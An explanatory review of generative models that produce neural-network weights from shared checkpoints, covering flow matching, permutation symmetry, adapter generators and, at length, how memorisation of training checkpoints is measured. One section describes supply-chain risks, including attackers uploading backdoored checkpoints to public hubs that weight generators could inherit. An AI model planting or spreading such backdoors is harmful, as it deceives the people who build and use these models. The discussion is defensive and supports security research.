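# Safety and provenance risks of generating neural network weights from shared checkpoints

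## How weight generators learn from checkpoints, and what they can inherit

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors on example data and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. A large language model has billions of weights, and training it is slow and expensive. A weight generator is a generative model, like those that make pictures or text, but it outputs weights for a neural network. It learns from networks that people have already trained and produces the weights of a new one in seconds or minutes.

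A weight generator learns from checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's weights taken during or after training. A collection of checkpoints used as a dataset is called a model zoo. The builder of a research zoo chooses the training data, training settings and architecture (the arrangement of layers) of every member, and so has a record of all three. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists one such zoo with 320,000 small image classifiers, most of them intermediate saves from about 16,000 training runs.

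A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload and download checkpoints. The best known, Hugging Face, holds more than a million, according to Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), who argue in *Position* that researchers should treat checkpoints as a kind of data in their own right. Documentation on hubs is poor. For *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) gathered about two thousand vision models from Hugging Face. Of these, 31 per cent had names with no hint of the architecture, and about half came with no information on their training data.

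### From stored weights to a working network

A checkpoint is too long and irregular to feed directly to a generative model. Falk and colleagues flatten each layer into a row of numbers, cut the row into pieces of equal length, called tokens, and pad the last piece with zeros. They give each token three numbers that mark its position in the whole network, its layer, and its position within that layer. They then use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the tokens into a shorter latent code and a decoder rebuilds the tokens from that code. Training penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt tokens. Decoding a latent code that doesn't correspond to any stored checkpoint produces the weights of a new network.

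The remaining problem is to find codes that decode into useful weights, and many recent systems do this with flow matching. Let w₁ be the code of a trained network and w₀ a list of random numbers of the same length. On the straight line between them, the point at time t (running from 0 to 1) is w_t = (1 − t)w₀ + t·w₁. A network v takes w_t and t as input and is trained to predict the direction of travel, w₁ − w₀, by minimising the squared error ‖v(w_t, t) − (w₁ − w₀)‖², averaged over many random starts, times and zoo members. To generate a new code, one draws fresh noise and follows v in small steps until t reaches 1. Diffusion models are similar, but they add noise to trained weights in stages and learn to undo each stage. Both kinds of model can also take a condition as input, such as a description of the task.

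*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (Biggs, Soro and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the whole process. The researchers trained one GPT-2-type language model for the first 85 per cent of its schedule, copied it 100 times, and trained each copy for the remaining 15 per cent, most of them on a unique blend of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They did this at three model sizes, the largest with 355 million weights. They reduced each network to 50 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the members of a population differ most, and trained a flow-matching model to learn how those numbers depend on the blend. Given a blend held back from its training, this model generated 50 numbers, which a decoder expanded into a full set of weights. The researchers ran the resulting network with no further training.

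The generated model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, differed from that of the actually trained model by 4.1 to 5.1 per cent on average. This is a modest improvement over the retrieval baseline, which returns the stored checkpoint with the nearest blend and was off by 5.8 to 6.0 per cent.

Inheritance is easy to see in this design because principal component analysis can only rebuild a network as the average of the zoo plus weighted differences between its members. Every weight in a generated model is therefore a weighted sum of the corresponding weights in the trained ones. Biggs and colleagues also had to fit the compression on every member, including the ones they held back from the flow model, and list this as a limitation. An autoencoder's mixing of its sources is much harder to trace, but it still learns from the zoo what a working network looks like.

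### Permutation symmetry and distance

Images have a fixed layout, with the sky above the ground. Weights do not. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x) + 5·max(0, −x)

Suppose a network f has two hidden units. The first has incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 5. Stored with the incoming weights first, the network is the vector (3, −1, 2, 5). Swapping the two units changes the vector to (−1, 3, 5, 2) but leaves f(x) the same for every x, because the output is still the sum of the same two terms. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with n hidden units has n! orderings, or about 3.6 million for ten units.

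The usual measure of the distance between two weight vectors is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. For the two vectors above, the differences are 4, −4, −3 and 3, so the distance is √50, or about 7.1. This is more than the length of either vector (6.2), even though the two networks compute the same function. Changing the original's final weight from 5 to 4 moves the vector a distance of only 1, but lowers the output at x = −1 from 5 to 4. A small L2 distance suggests a copy, at least when the networks are large, but a large distance isn't evidence against copying until someone has matched up the hidden units.

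Because of permutation symmetry, the weights of two independently trained networks may look unrelated even where the networks have learned the same thing. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, describe the two standard ways to handle this. The first is to align every checkpoint to a common reference before training the generator, which is approximate and requires matching architectures. The second is to avoid the problem by building the zoo from checkpoints saved along one training run, or from networks branched from a common parent, as Biggs and colleagues did. Both methods favour zoos that the researchers made themselves.

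Piven and colleagues' generator treats a network as a graph of units and connections, and reordering the units of its input reorders its output in the same way. They trained it on up to 100,000 independently trained networks without aligning them. One reason they give for this design is that networks in public repositories have no common ordering. Their approach weakens the accidental obstacle that permutation symmetry has posed to training on strangers' checkpoints.

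### The main families

Han and colleagues describe four early systems that recur throughout this literature. Hyper-Representations is an autoencoder trained on a zoo of small networks, and it generates new networks from sampled latent codes. G.pt uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to apply diffusion to checkpoints, and was trained on tens of millions of them. HyperDiffusion generates implicit neural representations, tiny networks that each store a single object such as a 3D shape, so generating a network amounts to generating a shape. P-diff trains on checkpoints saved during one optimisation run, compressing them with an autoencoder and running diffusion on the codes. In later tests, summarised by Piven and colleagues, all four systems largely reproduced their training checkpoints or blends of them.

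A newer family generates adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change the behaviour of a larger model. The dominant form is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes a d × k weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the frozen matrix. A generator that cannot produce a whole language model may well be able to produce an adapter.

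In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models on a range of datasets and saved the adapters. They paired each adapter with a batch of prompts from its own training data, then trained a generator to produce the adapter's weights from the prompts, minimising the squared error against the saved weights. Given prompts from a dataset outside its training, the generator produces an adapter in seconds. On seven common-sense reasoning tests, the generated adapters scored on average 21 percentage points higher than the adapters used to train the generator. This comparison favours the generator more than it may appear to, because those training adapters had been fitted to datasets other than the one being tested.

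### Hypernetworks that need no zoo

A hypernetwork also outputs the weights of another network, and writers often use "hypernetwork" and "weight generator" loosely. The two differ in their training signal, which matters for inheritance. A zoo-trained generator learns to match stored weights. In the usual hypernetwork, as Han and colleagues explain, the target network attempts the task with the generated weights, and its error is backpropagated to update the hypernetwork. This training uses ordinary task data and doesn't need checkpoints as examples.

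Text-to-LoRA, which turns a written description of a task into an adapter, can be trained on existing adapters or by supervised fine-tuning on the tasks themselves. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained it on nine existing adapters and found that it could also compress hundreds of them. Only training on existing adapters exposes the generator to whatever is wrong with them.

The largest system is trained with a task loss. *HY-WU (Part I)* (Tencent HY Team, 2026) describes a generator that writes a new adapter for every image-editing request. It presents not having to collect checkpoints as an advantage, because collecting them had limited the scaling of earlier methods. This avoids the separate risk that comes from a checkpoint zoo, but the adapter acts on a frozen base model, and any fault in that model remains.

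### Scale, and where the checkpoints come from

| System | What it generates | Checkpoints used as training examples |
|---|---|---|
| RPG, as Wang and colleagues describe it | Complete vision networks, up to about 200 million weights | Saved by its developers while fine-tuning pretrained models |
| Biggs and colleagues | Complete GPT-2 models of 51, 124 and 355 million weights | 300 trained for the purpose |
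| Liang and colleagues | Adapters for models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights | Adapters trained for the purpose |
| Charakorn and colleagues | Adapters for models of up to 8 billion weights | Existing adapters, or none |
| Falk and colleagues | Vision networks of many architectures | 2,000 downloads from Hugging Face |
| Tencent HY Team | Adapters of 0.72 billion weights for an 80-billion-weight model | None |

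Nobody in this group generates a complete network close to the size of a leading language model, and Wang and colleagues say this remains an open problem. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 review of adapter methods, generated adapters usually perform worse than directly fine-tuned ones, and the approach has not yet been proven on larger general-purpose models. Tencent's system weakens the second point, but only for generators that learn without a model zoo.

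The right-hand column matters more for safety than the middle one. Most published generators learn from checkpoints that the researchers made themselves, and a team that trains its own zoo is unlikely to poison it. But even these zoos build on earlier models. Liang and colleagues' adapters, for example, all modify Qwen2.5, which another organisation trained.

The chain is longer in *Adapters as Data*, where Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a sample of some 65,000 adapters released by another team. Each adapter teaches an image generator to draw a particular synthetic face, and sampling from the autoencoder's latent space produced adapters for new faces. All the adapters modify Realistic Vision, a community-made variant of the image generator Stable Diffusion. So each new adapter builds on work by the makers of Stable Diffusion, the makers of the variant,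 the team that trained the original adapters and the team that trained the autoencoder. *Adapters as Data* also notes that public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, which makes this kind of reuse an obvious next step.

Falk and colleagues went furthest in this direction. They queried Hugging Face for models tagged for image classification, segmentation, depth estimation or object detection, and found 22,055. They kept the first 2,200 that passed two checks, using 2,000 for training and 200 for validation. A model had to load properly, which ruled out checkpoints with missing weights, badly saved files and models that needed to run remote code to start. It also had to split into tokens. The resulting dataset contained 171 billion weights. They say they deliberately did no manual curation beyond these checks. Neither check tests what a network has learned, so a checkpoint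 with a backdoor would pass both as easily as a sound one.

The model generates weights, although the title of their paper refers to representations, and most of the experiments test the generated weights. It encodes one or more trained networks as anchors, samples new codes near them, and decodes the samples into weights. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 12 million weights, the team tested the generated networks without further training. A smaller version of the model reached 41 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class test where guessing gives 10 per cent and ordinary training achieves far more than 41. A larger version did better, and on four of five datasets it beat a comparable model trained on laboratory zoos.

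Larger networks with generated weights performed at or barely above chance. After a few rounds of fine-tuning, they outperformed networks trained from scratch with the same settings, so at that size the generator supplies starting points rather than finished models. It also gave a useful starting point for a GPT-2 language model, although the team had collected only vision models.

To see which downloaded checkpoints the results depended on, the team retrained the model on one architecture family at a time and again generated ResNet-18s. Training on 360 ResNets produced networks that performed at chance on CIFAR-10, while training on 2,000 vision transformers, which have a different design, produced networks with 31 per cent accuracy. The transformer set contained about seventeen times as many tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dataset size from that of architecture.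 It does show that a generated network can owe its abilities to checkpoints of another architecture, so anyone tracing a fault in it could not limit the search to models that resemble it.

### The concern, and the three parties to it

Wang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on checkpoint zoos "can inherit proprietary weights, backdoors, biases, or contamination". All four can pass from a stored checkpoint to a new network.

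- **Proprietary weights** pass through if the generator memorises, that is, reproduces particular training checkpoints exactly or nearly. The output may then contain weights that belong to someone else.
- **A backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. A classifier might work normally on every road sign except those with a certain sticker.
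- **Biases** are systematic skews, for instance higher error rates for some groups of people, which a source network took from its own training data.
- **Contamination** is unwanted material in the zoo: defective checkpoints, networks trained on the test data that will later grade them, or the outputs of earlier generators.

In the same passage, Wang and colleagues call this a "model-supply-chain" problem and name five responses. Provenance is a record of who made a checkpoint, from what, and how. Lineage tracking follows the chain of parent models behind it. Memorisation tests look for copies in the generator's output, and safety audits look for harmful behaviour. Quarantine keeps untrusted checkpoints isolated and out of training until they pass set checks. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues add watermarks for generated weights and controlled access to the training collections,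 and they ask anyone who releases a public generator to do the screening before release.

This is thin evidence. The warning is the last of four obstacles to scaling, after three technical ones, and no experiment on inheritance accompanies it. "Can inherit" means only that inheritance is possible, with no estimate of how often, or how strongly, a backdoor in one checkpoint out of two thousand would turn up in a generated network. Han and colleagues do not provide an estimate either. They find in their survey that most work in the field pursues performance and efficiency, "leaving security largely unexplored". They propose research on detecting suspicious patterns in weights and on neutralising harmful components without full retraining, and they mention risks inherited from contaminated training data in half a sentence.

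How serious each risk is depends on whose position one takes, and there are three to consider.

A contributor is whoever trained a checkpoint and then shared it or lost control of it. Contributors can be victims, as when a company's weights reappear in the output of somebody else's generator, or attackers who upload a backdoored network in the hope that someone building a model zoo will collect it. These cases call for opposite protections, because a victim wants assurance that the checkpoint leaves no recognisable trace in the output, while everyone else wants an attacker's traces to be easy to find.

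The zoo builder gathers checkpoints and, in most of the work so far, also trains the generator. Only the builder can inspect the files before training and leave any out. Inspection was easy for Liang and colleagues because they had also contributed the checkpoints. Builders who download from a hub get the weights but seldom their history, and they cannot study each checkpoint closely when there are two thousand. Some files on hubs also carry malicious code that runs when the file is loaded, which puts these builders at risk before training begins.

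A cautious user of a network trained in the usual way can ask for its training data and logs. A network taken straight from a zoo-trained generator has no training run of its own. The closest substitute is a list of the checkpoints in the zoo, with any records about each, which the user depends on the builder to provide.

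## Memorised weights: how copying is defined and measured

Researchers have measured copying more directly than any other kind of inheritance. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that Hyper-Representations, G.pt, HyperDiffusion and p-diff mostly return copies or blends of their training checkpoints. The G.pt, HyperDiffusion and p-diff teams had each reported evidence against memorisation. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared the generated networks with different things.

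### Replicas, interpolations and new solutions

A replica has nearly the same weights as one particular training checkpoint, apart from any reordering of hidden units. An interpolation has a weight vector close to a blend of several training checkpoints, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ, where the w's are the checkpoints and the a's are non-negative and add up to 1. A new solution performs the task but differs from every training checkpoint about as much as a separately trained network would. The definition includes performance because a list of random numbers is also far from every checkpoint.

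Copying is a matter of degree. Zeng and colleagues compare generated networks with networks that anyone could obtain in simpler ways, such as by training another one or damaging an existing one. They set no cut-off distance below which a network counts as a copy.

People can usually spot a copied image by finding the most similar training image and comparing the two by eye. Copied weights are much harder to spot by eye, and numerical comparisons can mislead. Permutation symmetry can make a perfect copy look unrelated to its source, as in the two-unit example above. If a hidden unit uses the activation function tanh, multiplying its incoming and outgoing weights by −1 also leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Together, these two symmetries give a layer of ten such units 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent sets of weights, or about 3.7 billion.

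Comparing behaviour is unaffected by both symmetries but has the opposite problem, because networks trained separately on an easy task agree on almost every input. The zoo used to train G.pt includes thousands of small classifiers of handwritten digits, trained from different random starts. On average, a classifier gives the same answer as its nearest neighbour in the zoo on 97.9 per cent of test images, although none was copied from another. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared both weights and behaviour.

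### Distance to the nearest training checkpoint

They began with the weights. For a generated network g, they found the training checkpoint at the smallest L2 distance:

d(g) = min over i of ‖g − wᵢ‖

G.pt's developers shuffled the hidden units of the checkpoints during training, so its outputs could be copies in a different order. For generators of this kind, the minimum also runs over every reordering π of each checkpoint:

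d(g) = min over i and π of ‖g − π(wᵢ)‖

An exhaustive search was possible because the digit classifiers have a single hidden layer of ten units. Networks with hundreds of units per layer require approximate matching, which *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta et al., 2026) uses to align networks before training a newer generator on them.

The Hyper-Representations autoencoder reconstructs even its training checkpoints inaccurately, and the reconstructed networks classify worse than the originals. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the method's generated weights with these reconstructions instead of the original checkpoints. A small distance in this comparison shows that sampling added little to what the autoencoder had stored, but someone searching for the original weights could miss the match.

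Zeng and colleagues compare each generated checkpoint's distance from the training checkpoints with a baseline, which is the distance from each training checkpoint to the nearest other training checkpoint. For three of the four systems, the training checkpoints in this comparison come from separate runs, so the baseline measures how far apart ordinary training leaves two networks. If a generator produced new solutions, its outputs should lie about that far from the training checkpoints.

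Of the networks HyperDiffusion generated, 94.4 per cent lay within a distance of 10 of some training checkpoint, while no two training checkpoints were closer than 50. The table gives the average distances for all four systems. They are comparable only within a row, because the systems' networks differ in size and kind.

| Generator and what it generates | Training checkpoints compared | Mean distance from a training checkpoint to the nearest other | Mean distance from a generated network to the nearest training checkpoint | Performance: training checkpoints | Performance: generated networks |
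|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations: classifiers of house-number photographs | 2,896 | 50.0 | 8.11 | 65.2% accuracy | 57.5% accuracy |
| G.pt: classifiers of handwritten digits | 10,228 | 3.64 | 2.25 | 94.4% accuracy | 94.0% accuracy |
| HyperDiffusion: aeroplane shapes | 2,749 | 109.5 | 7.03 | 0.026 shape error (lower is better) | 0.036 shape error |
| P-diff: two layers of an image classifier | 300 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 76.9% accuracy | Slightly higher |

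The evidence of copying is much stronger for some methods than for others. HyperDiffusion's outputs are about sixteen times closer to the zoo than the zoo's members are to one another. Hyper-Representations' outputs are about six times closer, and G.pt's only 1.6 times. P-diff's outputs are farther from the zoo than the zoo's members are from one another, but for a reason other than novelty, discussed below.

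The team also checked matches by eye. They displayed the values of 64 randomly chosen weights as coloured strips, with each generated network above its three nearest training checkpoints. In almost every case, at least one of the three was nearly identical to the generated network. The exceptions were the G.pt and HyperDiffusion outputs farthest from the training checkpoints, and the HyperDiffusion example produced a malformed aeroplane.

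An expanded version of *Generative Modeling of Weights*, published in 2026 at the computer-vision conference CVPR, adds a formal test devised by Meehan and colleagues. It needs n real checkpoints that the generator never saw. One mixes them with m generated networks, sorts the whole collection by distance to the nearest training checkpoint, and adds up the ranks of the generated ones. Call this sum R. Then

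U = R − m(m + 1)/2

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

When networks are ranked by their distance from the training checkpoints, Z is near zero if the generated networks are spread evenly among the unseen real ones. Copies rank lowest and make Z strongly negative, while a positive Z means that the generated networks lie farther from the training checkpoints than real networks do. The scores were −13.6 for Hyper-Representations, −8.5 for G.pt and −30.8 for HyperDiffusion. These scores are not comparable with one another because the tests used different numbers of unseen checkpoints. But −30.8 is the lowest score possible with the 666 generated and 606 unseen networks in the HyperDiffusion test, so every generated aeroplane network was closer to the training checkpoints than any unseen real one was.

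### Overlap in errors

Small differences in weights can change what a network does, so Zeng and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs. For classifiers, they mapped the regions of input space that each network assigns to each class. The maps for generated networks were nearly identical to those for their nearest training checkpoints. HyperDiffusion's aeroplanes matched their nearest training shapes except in small details such as the edges of the wings.

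The simplest numerical measure of copying is how often two networks make the same prediction. In Hyper-Representations, generated networks agreed with their nearest training checkpoints on 98.5 per cent of test images, while training checkpoints agreed with their own nearest neighbours on 75.6 per cent, which suggests copying. For G.pt the figures were 98.2 and 97.9 per cent, which is little evidence either way, because accurate classifiers agree on most images anyway. Two classifiers that are each right 94.5 per cent of the time must agree on at least 89 per cent of images, since their errors can cover at most 11 per cent between them.

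A better measure for accurate networks considers only the mistakes. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of test images that two networks get wrong, their similarity is the intersection over union:

IoU = |I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁ ∪ I₂|

Suppose that networks A, B and C each misclassify 10 of 100 images. A and B share 8 of these errors, so 12 images are misclassified by at least one of them, and the IoU is 8/12, or 0.67. A and C share only 2, which gives 2/18, or 0.11. All three networks are 90 per cent accurate, but A and B are much more alike than A and C. The measure ignores which wrong answer a network gives, so if one network labels a cat as a dog and another labels it as a lorry, they count as making the same error.

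To score a generated classifier, Zeng and colleagues computed the IoU between its errors and those of every training checkpoint, and kept the highest value. A low maximum means that its errors overlap little with those of any training checkpoint. For HyperDiffusion, which has no classification errors to compare, they used the Chamfer distance. This metric samples points on the surfaces of two shapes and averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other shape. A large distance to every training shape indicates novelty, and a small distance to some unseen test shape indicates quality.

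*HyperDiffusion* (Erkoç, Ma and colleagues, 2023) had used the same distance to argue for novelty. The paper displayed generated shapes next to their three nearest training shapes and concluded that the system does not simply memorise. This comparison can show that an output is not an exact duplicate, but it doesn't establish how different a shape must be to count as new. Slight damage to a stored network will also produce a shape that no training example matches exactly.

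### The noise-addition baseline

Zeng and colleagues built a simple baseline for the generators by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of copied training checkpoints. They adjusted the noise until these copies were about as dissimilar from the training checkpoints as the generated networks were, measured by maximum IoU for classifiers and Chamfer distance for shapes. They then compared the quality of the noisy copies and the generated networks.

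Adding enough noise to a network's weights makes it less like the original, but also worse at its task. A generator that had learned what makes weights perform well should be able to produce networks that differ from the training checkpoints as much as noisy copies do, while losing less performance. G.pt and Hyper-Representations failed this test. At the same level of similarity to the training checkpoints, noisy copies were often at least as accurate as the generated networks. For HyperDiffusion, shapes from the generated networks and shapes from the noisy copies did not differ significantly in novelty or quality.

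If a generator only ties with the noise baseline, the novelty its developers observed is no more than noise would produce. This removes the main reason to believe that the generator does something other than retrieve a checkpoint and perturb it, but it doesn't prove that the generator works that way. G.pt's distances alone are not very striking, so most of the evidence that it memorises comes from this comparison and the Z score.

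Only p-diff generated networks that were more accurate than equally novel copies of the training checkpoints with noise added. Its networks were also slightly more accurate than the original checkpoints.

### P-diff and the average of one training run

*Neural Network Diffusion* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reported large differences between the predictions of generated and training networks, and concluded that p-diff synthesises new weights. It based this conclusion partly on error overlap, a measure that Zeng and colleagues later adopted from it for their critique. Zeng, Yin and Liu co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the critique.

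To build p-diff's zoo, its developers train a classifier until its accuracy stops improving, then train it for another 300 steps and save a checkpoint after each one. In the standard setting, these extra steps change only the last two normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, and p-diff generates only those layers. The 300 checkpoints are therefore successive versions of one network that differ only in those two layers.

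The distance between neighbouring checkpoints is a misleading yardstick. Neighbours are only one small update apart, at a mean distance of 0.3, so any network that isn't itself a step in the sequence looks distant by comparison. Zeng and colleagues got a fairer scale by training more networks of the same design from scratch, which averaged 46.1 from one another. P-diff's training checkpoints averaged 6.9 from one another over all pairs, and its generated networks averaged 6.3 from the training checkpoints. P-diff's outputs thus fall in a small region that its single training run had already covered.

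When the team plotted individual weights, the generated values clustered around the mean of the training values, near the middle of that region. This clustering also explains the gain in accuracy. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so late in training the weights fluctuate around a good setting, and averaging many checkpoints cancels some of the fluctuation. Researchers already knew that averaging networks fine-tuned from a common parent can improve accuracy.

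Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation with two more baselines. One averages the weights of 16 randomly chosen training checkpoints. The other fits a separate Gaussian to each weight's 300 training values and draws a new value from it. Both produced networks that closely matched p-diff's in accuracy and maximum error overlap. The Gaussian result is more damaging to the case for p-diff, because that baseline draws each weight independently and ignores any relations between weights, so anything p-diff had learned about those relations gave it no visible advantage.

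The original p-diff results already suggested that generating weights gives little or no accuracy gain over averaging checkpoints. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, an image classification test with 100 classes, Wang, Tang and colleagues reported 77.4 per cent accuracy for the best training checkpoint, 77.7 for the averaged checkpoints and 77.9 for the best of 200 networks generated by p-diff. The mean over the generated networks was 77.7 per cent, the same as averaging. With a large vision transformer on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, all three methods scored 85.1 per cent.

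Zeng and colleagues later retrained p-diff on ImageNet checkpoints to test whether the narrow range of images in CIFAR-100 had caused the lack of variety. More varied images didn't help much when all the checkpoints came from one run. According to the 2026 version of their paper, 84.4 per cent of the generated values fell within one standard deviation of the training mean, compared with 68.7 per cent of the training values, and p-diff still did no better than the interpolation baselines.

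An average of checkpoints from one network inherits ownership claims and flaws much as a replica does. The network's owner has much the same grounds for complaint, and a flaw that persists through the last 300 steps is in every checkpoint, so averaging doesn't dilute it. An average over unrelated networks could be different, but p-diff's standard experiments provide no evidence about that.

### Attempts to reduce copying

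Image generators also memorise, and their developers have found several ways to reduce this. Zeng and colleagues tried these methods on Hyper-Representations, G.pt and HyperDiffusion. For each method, they measured the mean distance to the nearest training checkpoint and the quality of the outputs, because a generator can also increase that distance by producing bad networks.

Shorter training gives a generator less time to fit individual examples. Stopping Hyper-Representations after a third of its usual training cut the accuracy of its networks from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent and slightly reduced their distance from the zoo, from 8.11 to 7.86. The same change had little effect on accuracy or distance for G.pt or HyperDiffusion.

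Making the generators larger did not reduce copying, and making them smaller had mixed effects. Narrowing HyperDiffusion increased the distance most, from 7.03 to 22.47, but this was still far below the 109.5 between real checkpoints, and its shapes got somewhat worse. G.pt with fewer layers reached 3.70, just above its yardstick of 3.64, but its networks' accuracy fell from 94.0 to 86.6 per cent, so the distance may reflect damage more than novelty.

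The team also tried two forms of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout randomly switches off part of the generator at each training step. At a rate of 20 per cent, it reduced the distance for Hyper-Representations to 7.26 and the accuracy to 44.7 per cent. Adding Gaussian noise to the training weights left Hyper-Representations almost unchanged and moved HyperDiffusion's outputs closer to the zoo, at a distance of 3.24.

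Zeng and colleagues conclude that no change substantially improved novelty without harming performance, and that the gains were much smaller than the gap between generated and real networks. This is fair for Hyper-Representations and HyperDiffusion, but it slightly understates the gain for G.pt, where 20 per cent dropout raised the distance from 2.25 to 3.13, well over half of the way to 3.64, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Distance alone does not show whether those networks would outperform noisy copies of equal novelty.

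The remaining remedy, permutation augmentation, adds reordered copies of each checkpoint to the zoo, with the aim of teaching the generator to ignore the order. The team tried it on HyperDiffusion with one, three and seven extra orderings per checkpoint, and doubled the training time to compensate. With one extra ordering, the system no longer produced recognisable shapes, and with three or seven, its training failed to converge.

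HyperDiffusion may be unusually vulnerable to this. Erkoç and colleagues train one network from random weights, then start all the others from its trained weights. They note that this keeps the networks' weights relatively close together. It probably also keeps corresponding hidden units in the same positions, an order that shuffling the units destroys.

Hyper-Representations already trains with reordered networks, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether its autoencoder had learned that reordering leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. They passed a network and a reordered version of it through the autoencoder and compared the two reconstructions, which would behave identically if it had learned this symmetry. The reconstructions' accuracy differed by 6.01 percentage points on average, and their errors had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.62. For networks changed only by sign flips, the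 accuracy difference was 5.82 points and the IoU was 0.19. Two unrelated networks in the zoo differ in accuracy by 12.72 points on average, so the autoencoder treated equivalent networks as substantially different.

Augmentation helps in some designs. *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues, 2022), which introduced G.pt, reports that the generator could badly overfit without it. G.pt receives a starting network as input, and its developers apply the same reordering to the input and the target, so the generator can infer from the input which ordering to use. HyperDiffusion starts from noise alone, which gives it no information about the ordering.

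### Suggested causes

By 2026 the team had moved from trying remedies for memorisation to looking for its causes. The conference abstract of *Generative Modeling of Weights* suggests three: too little data, generators with too many parameters, and designs that make too little use of the structure of weight data. It qualifies these with "potentially", and they are not equally well supported.

The most encouraging evidence for builders of generators concerns the amount of training data. Zeng and colleagues enlarged G.pt's zoo from 2.1 million to 20.4 million checkpoints. The mean distance from generated networks to the zoo rose from 2.25 to 2.78. The baseline distance, measured among the zoo's own members, fell from 3.64 to 2.70, as expected when each member has more potential neighbours. The Z score rose from −8.5 to 3.5, so by this test the copying had stopped.

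The same approach failed with Hyper-Representations. Expanding its zoo from 2,896 to 24,136 checkpoints raised the mean distance only from 8.11 to 9.24, compared with a reference value of about 48, and left the Z score at −13.6. A still larger zoo might work, but the team takes the result as a sign of a more basic problem with the design. That would fit the autoencoder's failure to recognise reordered networks.

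The clearest evidence of excess capacity comes from an experiment on HyperDiffusion in which researchers replaced every weight in its training networks with random values and trained the generator again. Random weights have no pattern to learn beyond their overall distribution. Yet the generated networks lay at a mean distance of 0.8 from the nearest training example, while the training examples were 16.0 apart, so the generator had stored the training examples. It has 1.4 billion weights, and its whole model zoo contains 101 million numbers. This doesn't prove that it stores real networks for the same reason, but it shows that neither its size nor its training prevents it from doing so.

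The generator is also larger than the zoo for Hyper-Representations (223 million weights against 7.1 million numbers) and p-diff (9.6 million against 0.6 million). The comparison is less clear for G.pt. Its 378 million weights exceed the 81 million numbers in the final checkpoints of the runs it was trained on, but it learned from about 200 checkpoints per run, which together contain some 17 billion numbers. Many of those numbers are close to redundant, since checkpoints from the same run resemble each other.

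The main evidence for the third suggestion, that the generators neglect the structure of weights, is that augmentation failed. Zeng and colleagues recommend architectures that respect the symmetries by design, as some newer generators do. They also examined whether weights are inherently harder to model than images by estimating intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent variables needed to describe how the items in a dataset vary. One estimate was 12 for images of handwritten digits and 85 for the weights of networks trained to classify them. They say it is unclear whether this difference causes the memorisation.

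A comparison with an image generator is suggestive but has the same limitation. A standard diffusion model trained on 100 or 500 photographs of flowers often reproduced them, but one trained on 2,749, the size of HyperDiffusion's zoo, produced new flowers. The image generator and the weight generator differ in size, architecture and training as well as in their data, and according to the 2026 version of the paper, any of these differences could account for the result.

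### G.pt's own nearest-neighbour test

Peebles and colleagues looked for memorisation in G.pt three years before Zeng and colleagues did, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. G.pt takes a starting network and a target, such as a low loss (the training measure of error), and generates the weights that training the network to that target should produce. They could therefore compare its output with a real training run that was not in its training data.

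The team gave G.pt the random starting weights of each held-out run and had it generate a trained version. The nearest-neighbour score is the percentage of held-out runs for which this output was closer, by plain L2 distance, to one of the 200 checkpoints saved during the same run than to any checkpoint in the training set. The score should be low for a generator that only returns stored networks and close to 100 for one that accurately predicts the result of training.

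G.pt scored 100 per cent for every target on CIFAR-10 and on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. It also scored 100 per cent for most targets on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but about 15 to 20 per cent for the lowest losses and error rates. Peebles and colleagues speculated that the MNIST zoo was too small, since it came from about a fifth as many training runs as the other two.

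Zeng and colleagues tested the MNIST generator with a target of zero loss, the setting where G.pt's developers had already found it weakest. The two papers' findings largely agree for that setting. The later experiment with ten times as many checkpoints also supports the developers' guess about the size of the zoo.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. G.pt works by adding an update to the starting weights it receives, and those weights are among the 200 checkpoints from the held-out run. An output that barely differed from the starting weights would therefore pass the test without predicting anything about training. This is a smaller concern for demanding targets, which the starting network cannot meet, but even a network that meets them may stay closer to its own starting weights than to the results of other runs. The test also does not account for reordering, so a copy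 of a training checkpoint with its hidden units shuffled would appear far from its source and could count as a success.

Peebles and colleagues' second argument is that changing the starting network alters G.pt's output more than changing the random noise does. They infer that G.pt does more than memorise one solution for each target. The inference is sound, but it does not rule out copying, because a generator that retrieved different stored checkpoints for different starting networks would show the same pattern.

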